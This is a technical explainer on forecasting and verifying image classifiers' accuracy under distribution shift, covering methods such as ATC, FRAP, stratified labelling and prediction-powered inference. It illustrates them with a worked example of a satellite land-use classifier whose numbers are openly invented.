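Four groups measured these methods on FMoW-WILDS, including Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points. The figures from Garg and colleagues are after temperature scaling.

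| Method | Garg and colleagues | Baek and colleagues | Roschewitz and Glocker | Li, Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.8 | 2.9 | | 4.0 |
| Difference of confidences | 4.5 | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| ATC | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 2.3–2.6 |
| Agreement of two networks | 5.7 | 9.0 | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| Agreement-on-the-line | | 1.3 | | |
| COT | | | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| COTT | | | | 8.8 |
| FRAP | | | | 2.7–3.4 |

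ATC's estimates were consistently good, with errors between 1.5 and 2.7 points. FRAP, the newest method, did slightly worse than ATC on these images but better on average over 18 groups of tests. COT's error was 2.0 points in one paper and 8.0 in the other. The two results come from different networks, and COT also depends on which labelled images supply the class proportions, but neither paper explains the difference.

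According to the accuracy line of Baek and colleagues, a network with 60% source accuracy loses about 7 points on this test set, so assuming no loss would give an error of about 7 points. ATC removes more than half of that error. A forecast that is off by 8 or 9 points is worse than making no adjustment.

For a region with unfamiliar buildings or crops, the new subtypes in BREEDS may again be a better guide than FMoW-WILDS. On those subtypes, the error of Garg and colleagues' best version of ATC ranged from 7 to 18 points across four datasets.

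### Ranking models is a different test

The largest comparison of these methods measures something else. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, collected 1,444 trained models and 29 test datasets and ran ten forecasting methods on them. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between a method's scores and the true accuracies of the models. They counted a method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7. The correlations for the three most relevant datasets were:

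| Method | FMoW-WILDS | iWildCam | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| COTT | 0.96 | 0.62 | −0.06 |
| Agreement-on-the-line | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Nuclear norm (confidence and variety of predictions) | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Class separation score of Xie and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| COT | 0.68 | 0.19 | −0.12 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

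No method, including the three left out of the table, reached 0.7 on either camera-trap dataset. But nine of the ten were effective on one set of artificially corrupted photographs, the kind of test that earlier papers relied on most.

These correlations compare many models on one fixed set of images, not one model across many regions. For Terra Incognita, Yu and colleagues averaged over several choices of test cameras, but each correlation still compares models.

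The 0.96 on FMoW-WILDS is less impressive than it looks, even for choosing between models. In Baek and colleagues' tests, source accuracy alone explained 99.8% of the variance in target accuracy on that dataset, after the probit transform, so it could rank the models almost perfectly without any target images. On iWildCam, source accuracy explained only 74% of the variance, so a good label-free ranking would have been far more useful there.

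A method can also rank models well but forecast their accuracy poorly, or the reverse. COTT ranked the FMoW-WILDS models almost perfectly in ODP-Bench, but its forecasts were off by 8.8 points in Li, Zhao and colleagues' test. A method that underestimates every model by about 9 points would produce both results. Difference of confidences had a correlation of only 0.17 but an error of 3.6 points. Its correlation is probably low because ODP-Bench scores it by the change in confidence alone, without adding the source accuracy. A model that is equally poor in both regions then gets a good score because its confidence has hardly changed.

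### Confident mistakes

The most serious weakness of output-based methods is that a classifier can be confident when it is wrong. This often happens when it has learned a spurious cue, a feature that often appears with a class in the training data but does not define it. In CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, most of the blond people in the training data are women, and Yu and colleagues report that ordinary classifiers confidently label blond men as not blond. In Waterbirds, the classifier learns that water birds appear on water, but the test images show them on land. The best rank correlation on CelebA was 0.60. On Waterbirds, ATC scored 0.22, and difference of confidences was the only method above 0.7.

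COT and COTT did worst, with correlations between −0.83 and −0.96 on these two datasets. Spurious cues may not be the only reason, because each test set contains only one class, which severely violates the methods' assumption that class proportions stay the same.

A changed background does not always cause this failure. On NICO++, where the test photographs show familiar objects in unfamiliar settings, nine of the ten methods were effective. Yu and colleagues suggest that the shift there is mostly covariate. They also tested models on one class at a time in a dataset without a strong spurious cue, and ATC's rank correlations stayed between 0.74 and 0.88.

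Confident mistakes are a risk with camera traps too. If nearly all the training pictures of a certain waterhole show zebras, the classifier may confidently label an impala at a similar waterhole as a zebra, and ATC would count that prediction as correct.

### The distance check

Roschewitz and Glocker combine confidence with distance in the embedding space. Their reasoning is that confidence means little for an image unlike anything in the training set. For each target image with embedding $f_i$, they find the $K = 25$ nearest training images $n_i^{(1)}, \dots, n_i^{(K)}$ and average the distances:

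$$d_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert f_i - n_i^{(k)} \rVert$$

The cut-off is the 99th percentile of the same quantity on held-out source images. Any target image above it counts as a mistake, whatever its confidence. If 650 of 1,000 target images pass ATC's threshold but 40 of those are above the cut-off, the forecast falls from 65% to 61%.

The check reduced ATC's error on all but one of Roschewitz and Glocker's datasets. On FMoW-WILDS, the error fell from 2.7 points to 2.1, and to 1.9 with a separate cut-off for each class. On iWildCam, it rose from 7.2 points to 7.9, and to 9.1 with separate cut-offs. They attribute the rise to rare species that were missing from the held-out source images, which made the cut-offs unreliable. Most wildlife collections have the same problem with rare species.

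When they set ATC's temperature and threshold separately for each predicted class and left out the distance check, the error on the two geographic datasets was 1.4 points for FMoW-WILDS and 5.4 for iWildCam, lower than with any version that used the check.

The distance check can only lower a forecast, so the forecast will be too low where images look unusual but the classifier still performs well. Roschewitz and Glocker argue that a low forecast that prompts an audit is safer than a high one that misleads the user. The check also does little to correct for spurious cues when the misleading image looks familiar. For example, the embedding of the impala at the waterhole may lie among those of the zebras.

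### Better starting models and outside references

Confident mistakes may be less common in classifiers built on large pretrained encoders. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) reports that such classifiers are substantially better calibrated under shift, whichever recalibration method is used, and that this is because of the pretraining, not the model's size. Including images that belong to none of the classes when fitting the temperature improved calibration further.

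ODP-Bench's results are consistent with this. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ATC and COTT ranked models better when the starting encoder was trained without class labels, and best when it was CLIP. Agreement-on-the-line, however, worked best with encoders trained on labels. Most of the FMoW-WILDS errors in the table come from older designs such as DenseNet121 and ResNet50, so a team that fine-tunes CLIP may get somewhat better forecasts from ATC than those errors suggest.

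An outside reference helps only if it makes different mistakes from the classifier. Over the 18 groups of tests, FRAP's average error was 6.5 points with CLIP and 7.3 with SigLIP, compared with about 8.5 for ATC. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced the outside model with random probabilities, the error was 8.1 points, so most of FRAP's advantage with CLIP came from CLIP's knowledge. Treating CLIP's answers as the truth gave an error of 10.3 points.

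On satellite images, using CLIP as a second model brought no gain over ATC. Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that FRAP depends on how well the outside model generalises, and CLIP learned mostly from web pictures. The error on FMoW-WILDS also depended heavily on CLIP's temperature. It was 8.1 points with no scaling, 3.4 with the automatic choice and 2.5 with a fixed value of 0.05. Web pictures over-represent Western countries, so CLIP may be weakest in the same places as the classifier. If the classifier is a fine-tuned CLIP model, the two models' predictions are also not independent.

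### Rare classes and small samples

Setting a separate temperature or threshold for each class helps because a network trained on classes of unequal size tends to be overconfident about the common ones and underconfident about the rare ones. A single temperature can match the overall accuracy because these errors cancel out, but they stop cancelling when the mix of species changes. The MOVAL tool in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea and also combines several confidence scores. It cut estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks, but the tests used everyday and medical images, not geographic ones.

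Class-by-class calibration also allows forecasts of measures other than accuracy, such as F1, which matters for wildlife surveys. Suppose the classifier labels ten pictures as impala, with an average calibrated probability of 0.8. The expected count is eight correct labels and two false alarms. If the impala probabilities on all the other pictures add up to 4, the classifier has probably missed about four impalas. The forecast F1 for the species is then 2 × 8 / (2 × 8 + 2 + 4) = 0.73. Averaging this over all species gives a forecast of macro-F1, the score that fell by a third at new camera sites.

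These methods need enough source images, including enough that the classifier gets wrong. Khramtsova, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Free Domain-Invariant Performance Prediction*, found that the errors of the source-based methods they tested, including ATC, DoC and COT, rose sharply when only 1% of the source data was available. A classifier with 95% accuracy makes about ten mistakes on 200 held-out images, so ATC's threshold depends on the ten lowest scores. Khramtsova and colleagues proposed a method that needs only the classifier and the target images, which suits users who download a model without its data. They tested it on digits and everyday objects. For ATC, a developer can spare users the need for source images by publishing the temperature and threshold with the model.

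The target sample also adds uncertainty. If 35% of 500 independent target images fall below the threshold, the true share could easily be 4 percentage points higher or lower. If the 500 images come from only five cameras, the uncertainty is much larger, for the same reasons as with embedding averages.

For a team with one classifier and a few hundred target images per region, ATC with class-by-class thresholds is a reasonable first choice. Classes with too few source images need the overall threshold instead; Roschewitz and Glocker set the cutoff at 20 images. The team can also run the agreement check for each region if it still has checkpoints from training. If a region's agreement points scatter as widely as they did on iWildCam, its forecast percentage deserves little trust.

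## Checking a forecast with a few labels and acting on it

Forecasts based on a distance and on the classifier's own confidence can be quite different for the same region. In the example below, we test both forecasts for one classifier with 100 labelled images. All numbers are invented.

### A forecast for a ninth biome

A ministry has a classifier that sorts satellite tiles into ten kinds of land use. Its developers trained it on tiles from eight biomes, and it gets 82% right on held-out sites there. The ministry wants to use it in a ninth biome, tropical dry forest, where most trees shed their leaves for several months a year. It makes the distance forecast in five steps:

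1. Draw 500 unlabelled tiles from 500 different places in the dry forest, with the mix of seasons and satellites expected in use.
2. Compute embeddings and keep 32 principal components, fitted to equal numbers of tiles from all nine biomes.
3. Measure the no-shift baseline. Between sets of 500 source sites, MMD² is below 0.004 in 95% of comparisons.
4. Measure the distance from the eight source biomes to the dry forest. It is 0.14, far above the baseline, so the shift is real.
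5. Retrain the linear head eight times, leaving out one biome each time, and record the distance and the accuracy drop.

| Biome left out | Distance (MMD²) | Drop | Drop on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperate broadleaf forest | 0.05 | 2 points | 7 points |
| Temperate conifer forest | 0.06 | 14 points | 8 points |
| Temperate grassland | 0.08 | 6 points | 10 points |
| Mediterranean scrub | 0.09 | 17 points | 11 points |
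| Boreal forest | 0.12 | 8 points | 14 points |
| Savanna | 0.13 | 21 points | 15 points |
| Tropical moist forest | 0.16 | 12 points | 18 points |
| Desert | 0.19 | 24 points | 21 points |

At a distance of 0.14, the fitted line $y = 2 + 100d$ gives a drop of 16 points, so the forecast accuracy is 66%. The prediction interval is ±16 points, which gives a range of 50% to 82%.

The line's R² is 0.42, about the same as GeoSpOT's best result on satellite images. But when the ministry refits the line without each biome in turn and predicts the drop in the omitted biome, the average error is 7.0 points. Guessing the average drop of the other seven biomes gives an average error of 6.9. The distance therefore adds little to knowing that this classifier's accuracy has dropped by between 2 and 24 points in new biomes.

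ATC forecasts a higher accuracy, 79%, because 79% of the dry-forest tiles score above the threshold set on held-out source tiles.

### When the two forecasts disagree

The forecasts are 13 points apart, though 79% is inside the range of the distance forecast. The tiles look different from those in the home region, but the classifier's confidence is nearly as high as it was there. The differences may be harmless, such as a new soil colour, or the classifier may be making mistakes with high confidence.

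The ministry can check the forecast for signs of error before it labels any tiles from the new region. Each time it holds out a source biome, it can also run ATC on that biome and compare the forecast with the true accuracy. If ATC were 5 points too high on average and 14 points too high in savanna, the source biome whose dry season is most like the new region's, the 79% forecast would seem too high. The ministry could also look through the tiles farthest from any source tile, which would be especially useful if many of them showed bare trees.

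In the opposite case, where the distance is small but the ATC forecast is low, the tiles look familiar but the classifier is less confident about them. This suggests that the new region has more of the classes that the classifier already tends to get wrong.

A faulty data pipeline can also cause a disagreement. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, studied a model that predicts which customers will leave a music service. When customers really became less active, importance weighting estimated the model's F1 score to within 0.01. When a simulated database fault set half the customers' activity to zero, the estimate was off by 0.16, worse than the 0.09 error from assuming no change. The study used tabular data, but satellite images have similar faults, such as swapped colour bands or rescaled pixel values. The ministry can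 check for such faults by downloading some source-biome tiles through the new pipeline. If the classifier's predictions change on those tiles, the ministry should repair the pipeline before it considers retraining.

### What a forecast is worth in labels

If a share $p$ of $n$ independent labelled images is correct, the 95% interval for accuracy is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy, an estimate from 100 labelled images has a margin of ±9 points, and one from 400 has a margin of ±4.5. The ministry's distance forecast has a margin of ±16, about the same as an estimate from 32 labelled images. Labelling 32 tiles takes an expert about half an hour at a minute per tile, but it may take weeks if each label requires a field visit. The forecast is also more useful when there are many candidate regions, since matching its precision in 25 countries would take 800 labels.

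The same conversion works for the published ATC results if their errors follow a bell curve. An average error of 2.7 points, as on FMoW-WILDS, is equivalent to about 180 labels. Errors on the new subtypes in BREEDS range from 7 points, equivalent to 27 labels, to 18 points, equivalent to 4.

Once some labels exist, the forecast adds little information. Combining a forecast as informative as 32 labels with 100 real labels would narrow the interval from ±9 to ±7.8 percentage points, and only if the forecast has no systematic error. Reporting the forecast and the label-based estimate separately is safer.

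### Images from the same camera

The formula assumes independent images. Pictures from one camera are not independent, because the classifier tends to get them all right or all wrong. With $m$ images per camera and a correlation $\rho$ between the results for two images from the same camera, the effective number is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 20 images per camera and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 6.7, so 100 images count as about 15 independent ones. The interval is then ±23 points instead of ±9. Two images from each of 50 cameras would count as 77 and give ±10.

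Fergus allowed for this in his test of African camera-trap models by resampling whole camera sites. The method draws sites at random with replacement, keeps all the images from each, recomputes the accuracy, and repeats this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. SpeciesNet's accuracy in Malawi was 34.2%, with an interval of 30.3% to 38.1%. The interval from these 9,056 images was as wide as one from only about 570 independent images. For the best model, the same images were equivalent to about 1,500 independent ones, so the effective number depends on the classifier as well as the cameras.

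### Making labels go further

The cheapest improvement is to split the unlabelled images into groups, or strata, that probably differ in accuracy, and to label some from each. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, recommend this recipe:

1. Predict the chance that each answer is right, for example from the classifier's confidence.
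2. Group the images by that prediction.
3. Draw images at random within each group.
4. Label them.
5. Average the groups' accuracies, weighted by each group's share of all the images.

The ministry uses ATC's threshold to make two groups. Since 79% of the tiles are above it, 79 of its 100 labels go there and 21 go below. This is proportional allocation. The labels come from 100 different places, with these results:

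| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 58 | 21 | 79 |
| Below the threshold | 6 | 15 | 21 |
| All | 64 | 36 | 100 |

Accuracy on the labelled images is 64%, with an interval of 55% to 73%. ATC's forecast of 79% is outside that interval. It was 15 points too high because 21 wrong answers scored above the threshold and only 6 correct answers scored below it. The distance forecast of 66% was close, but its range was so wide that one success is weak evidence for the method.

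Stratifying made the 100 labels here as useful as about 117 unstratified ones. For one image classifier, Fogliato and colleagues measured gains of about tenfold on a set of small everyday photographs and fivefold on pictures of cars, but none on frames from a simulated 3D environment. The gain depends on how well the predictions separate right answers from wrong ones, so it will probably be smaller in regions where the classifier's confidence is misleading.

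Neyman allocation can improve on proportional allocation by giving more labels to groups whose outcomes vary more. Each group's share is proportional to $N_h S_h$, the number of images times the standard deviation of the outcome. Suppose two equal groups have accuracies of 98% and 60%. The standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.49, so of 100 labels, 22 go to the easy group and 78 to the hard one. These labels estimate overall accuracy as precisely as 167 random ones, compared with 128 under proportional allocation.

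Neyman allocation requires the forecaster to guess the standard deviations before labelling. If the classifier makes many confident mistakes, Neyman allocation puts too few labels where those mistakes occur. *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes a way to learn the standard deviations as labels arrive, but this requires an annotator who can work in stages. For a single batch of labels from a new region, proportional allocation is safer.

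Active testing chooses images one at a time. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, pick each image with a probability proportional to its expected error. This favours hard images, so a plain average would make the classifier look worse than it is. They correct for this by weighting each result. Let $r_m$ be the chance that the image chosen at step $m$ would have had if every image not yet labelled were equally likely, divided by the chance it actually had. With a pool of $N$ images and a budget of $M$ labels, the weight is

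$$v_m = 1 + (r_m - 1)\,\frac{N-M}{N-m}$$

When 100 of 1,000 images are labelled, the first image chosen has a weight of 1 if its chance of being chosen was 1 in 1,000, the same as every other image's. The weight is 0.32 if its chance was four times that, and 1.90 if it was half that.

In Kossen and colleagues' tests on small photographs, active testing needed about a quarter of the labels that random sampling did on two collections and about half on a harder one. But the expected errors used to choose images should come from a different model than the one being tested. When the researchers chose images using an overconfident network's own uncertainty, active testing did worse than random sampling. A random forest did best in that test because it made different mistakes from the network. A sample chosen to test one classifier may also be a poor test of another.

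### Correcting many predictions with a few labels

Prediction-powered inference combines the labelled images with a much larger unlabelled set. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for scientific measurements in general, and Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, applied it to a classifier's accuracy. With $n$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled images and confidence $p$, the estimate is

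$$\text{accuracy} \approx \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\mathbf{1}\{\text{image } i \text{ right}\} - \lambda p_i\big)$$

The sum over the unlabelled images is the average-confidence forecast. The other sum corrects it by adding accuracy minus average confidence on the labelled images. For now, take $\lambda = 1$. Suppose the ministry runs the classifier on 10,000 more tiles and average confidence is 80%. On the 100 labelled tiles, confidence averages 81% and accuracy is 64%, so the correction is −17 points and the estimate is 63%.

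The 95% interval is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{right}-p}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_p}{N}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{right}-p}$ is the variance of the difference between the outcome (1 or 0) and the confidence, and $\sigma^2_p$ is the variance of the confidence. With variances of 0.186 and 0.03, the interval is ±8.5 points, compared with ±9.4 from the labels alone, treated as one random sample. The labels now count as about 124.

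Boyeau and colleagues tested this on five networks and ImageNet photographs, and the estimates were as precise as if they had used about 50% more labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues used field labels and satellite-based predictions to estimate how much of the Amazon rainforest disappeared between 2000 and 2015. They needed 21 labels to show that any deforestation had occurred, compared with 35 without the method. For the share of galaxies with spiral arms, they needed 189 labels instead of 449. In all their applications, the interval from uncorrected predictions missed the true value.

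Poor predictions can make the estimate worse than using the labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) describes a version that chooses $\lambda$ from the data, so it can give bad predictions less weight or none. But with few labels, the choice of $\lambda$ is uncertain. According to *No Free Lunch* (2025), this version helps only if the correlation between predictions and truth exceeds $(n-2)^{-1/2}$, which is 0.2 for 27 labels and 0.1 for 102. The result is for normally distributed outcomes, so it is only a rough guide for answers that are right or wrong.

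*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of labels needed falls by about R² × 100%. In the ministry's example, confidence and correctness have a correlation of 0.45, so R² is about 0.2 and about a fifth fewer labels are needed.

These methods need the labelled images to be a random sample from the same pool as the unlabelled ones. If the ministry labels only tiles near roads, the correction applies only to those tiles. Clustered labels still carry less information than the same number of independent ones, so the interval should come from resampling whole sites.

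A team comparing several classifiers can get more accurate estimates from the same labels by evaluating the classifiers together. In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) use both kinds of data to model how all the classifiers' scores vary within each true class, and infer probable labels for the unlabelled examples. With 20 to 100 labels and 1,000 unlabelled examples, this reduced error by a factor of 5.1 compared with using the labels alone. The tests covered health records, text and molecules, but no images.

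### What an average hides

A classifier with acceptable average accuracy can still fail in a particular class or district. SpeciesNet's accuracy was 53.0% over three countries but 34.2% in Malawi's woodland. It found at most 22% of the pictures of rhinoceros, aardvark, roan antelope, common duiker and helmeted guineafowl, so it would be nearly useless for rhinoceros alerts. Fergus capped the number of pictures per species and warns that overall accuracy depends on the resulting mix of species. The share found for each species carries over to other places better than overall accuracy does.

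A classifier's accuracy can differ as much between habitats as between countries. *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026), a camera-trap model for African tropical forests, was 89% accurate in the forest interior and 72% accurate on riverbanks.

A hundred random labels reveal little about rare classes. If 3% of tiles show mines, the sample will contain about three of them, with a 5% chance of containing none. The ministry could label extra tiles classified as mines, which would reveal false alarms but not missed mines. To find missed mines, it needs an outside source, such as a register of mining permits.

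Checking many districts creates the opposite risk, a false alarm about a district where the classifier works well. Suppose a classifier is 70% accurate in each of ten districts, and the ministry labels 30 independent tiles in each. The lowest of the ten scores will typically be about 57% by chance alone. The ministry should test that district again with fresh labels before concluding that the classifier fails there.

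### Five choices

| Choice | Evidence that justifies it |
|---|---|
| Deploy | The whole interval from a random labelled sample is above the accuracy the use requires, and no important class or district is far below it |
| Deploy with human review | Labels show that most mistakes fall in a group of images that a simple rule can pick out, and people have time to check that group |
| Collect labels | The forecasts disagree, or the range includes the required accuracy, and the answer would change the decision |
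| Adapt or retrain | Labels show that accuracy is too low, and an expert can name the right class from the image |
| Withhold | Accuracy is too low or unknown, mistakes are costly, and nobody can review the output or label more images |

A forecast made without labels can justify collecting labels and help decide where to collect them first. If the forecast is wrong, some labelling is wasted. Deployment needs stronger evidence. Suppose the ministry requires 70% accuracy and the classifier truly achieves 75%. The ministry needs about 500 independent labels for an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the classifier passes. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) describes a test that can reduce the number needed by also using automatic labels, relying on them less when they prove inaccurate.

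The required accuracy depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. For wildlife alerts, Fergus notes that a missed animal raises no alert, while a wrongly named one still prompts someone to look. Misidentifying an animal is worse than missing it when a device acts on the answer without human review, as with a trap that arms when it recognises a predator. *Standing on Open Shoulders* recommends that such devices act only on very confident answers, take the safe action otherwise, and be tested first on local pictures of other species.

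With an accuracy interval of 55% to 73%, the ministry cannot deploy its classifier unaided, but adding human review looks more promising. If reviewers check the 21 tiles in every 100 below the threshold and make no mistakes, accuracy rises from 64% to 79%. If 14 of the 21 confident mistakes are leafless forest that the classifier called pasture, also reviewing every dry-season tile labelled "pasture" would raise accuracy to 93%. This estimate is optimistic, because the ministry found the pattern in the same labels that it used to calculate the gain. The ministry could test it by collecting 50 new labels from the tiles that nobody would review.

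Retraining needs labels for the cases the classifier gets wrong, here mostly leafless forest. *Standing on Open Shoulders* found that about 150 cropped pictures per species were enough on average for a useful regional model, and that further labels should cover new sites and easily confused species. Labels used for training cannot also be used to measure the new model's accuracy, so the ministry has to set some places aside for testing.

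Sometimes accuracy is low because the list of classes doesn't suit the region. *DeepForestVisionV2* has 64 classes, up from 35 in its predecessor. Accuracy rose from 62% to 86% at the edges of parks and stayed at 89% in the forest interior.

Some methods adapt a classifier to a new site without local labels. *Scout* (2026) cuts animals out of labelled iNaturalist pictures and pastes them onto empty frames from the new camera, matching the time of day. Each animal keeps its species label, so the results can be used as training pictures with the right background. These composite pictures cannot replace a check on real pictures from the site.

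### Estimating accuracy before adapting

Unsupervised domain adaptation continues training with labelled source images and unlabelled target images. A team that plans to use it has to choose an encoder and a source region, and trying every combination is slow. GeoSpOT's distances can help to choose training regions. Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, propose a score that covers both choices:

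1. Compute embeddings with the candidate encoder and scale each to length 1.
2. Find the centre of each class among the source images, also scaled to length 1.
3. For each target image, find the cosine distances to the nearest centre, $d_1$, and the second nearest, $d_2$.
4. Average $(d_2 - d_1)/d_2$ over the target images.

An image at a distance of 0.30 from "forest" and 0.40 from "pasture" scores 0.25. The score is near 1 when target images lie close to one class and far from the others, and 0 when they lie midway between two. It can differ between the two directions of a transfer, unlike MMD.

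Diniz and colleagues compared the score with published accuracies after adaptation on four benchmarks, which included photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches. The rank correlation over all the results was 0.88, against 0.37 for MMD. The 0.88 partly reflects differences between easy and hard benchmarks. Within individual benchmarks, the correlation was between 0.56 and 0.81. For a single target, which is what a user has, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.83.

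The score does not translate directly into accuracy. One transfer with a score of 0.251 reached 93.7% accuracy, and another with 0.239 reached 70.6%. A version of PAS that used the true target labels should have done better everywhere, but on the largest benchmark its correlation was only 0.21, compared with 0.56 for PAS. So PAS may work there for reasons other than the intended one.

PAS was weakest on images of several objects, which can lie close to the centre of one object's class but be labelled as another. Satellite tiles often combine fields, roads and houses, and none of the benchmarks tested a change of region, so PAS is best used to shortlist encoders.

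### Reporting the forecast

A forecast reported only as a percentage is easy to misread. Readers also need its range, the area, seasons and sensors it covers, the list of classes, and the assumption behind the method. The report should give the number of sites as well as images, and the method's errors on the reference regions. The team should report every forecast it made, including those that the labels contradicted. Writing the forecasts down before labelling starts prevents anyone from choosing the best one afterwards.

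For the ministry's classifier, an honest summary could read:

> The classifier labelled 64% of dry-forest tiles correctly (95% interval 55% to 73%). The test covered ten land-use classes and used 100 tiles, each from a different place, drawn at random across the year within two confidence groups. Before the test, the forecast from image distances was 66% (range 50% to 82%) and the forecast from the classifier's confidence was 79%. In eight earlier biomes, the distance forecast was off by 7 percentage points on average. Many of the confident mistakes were leafless forest labelled as pasture. The sample is too small to estimate accuracy by district or for rare classes such as mines.
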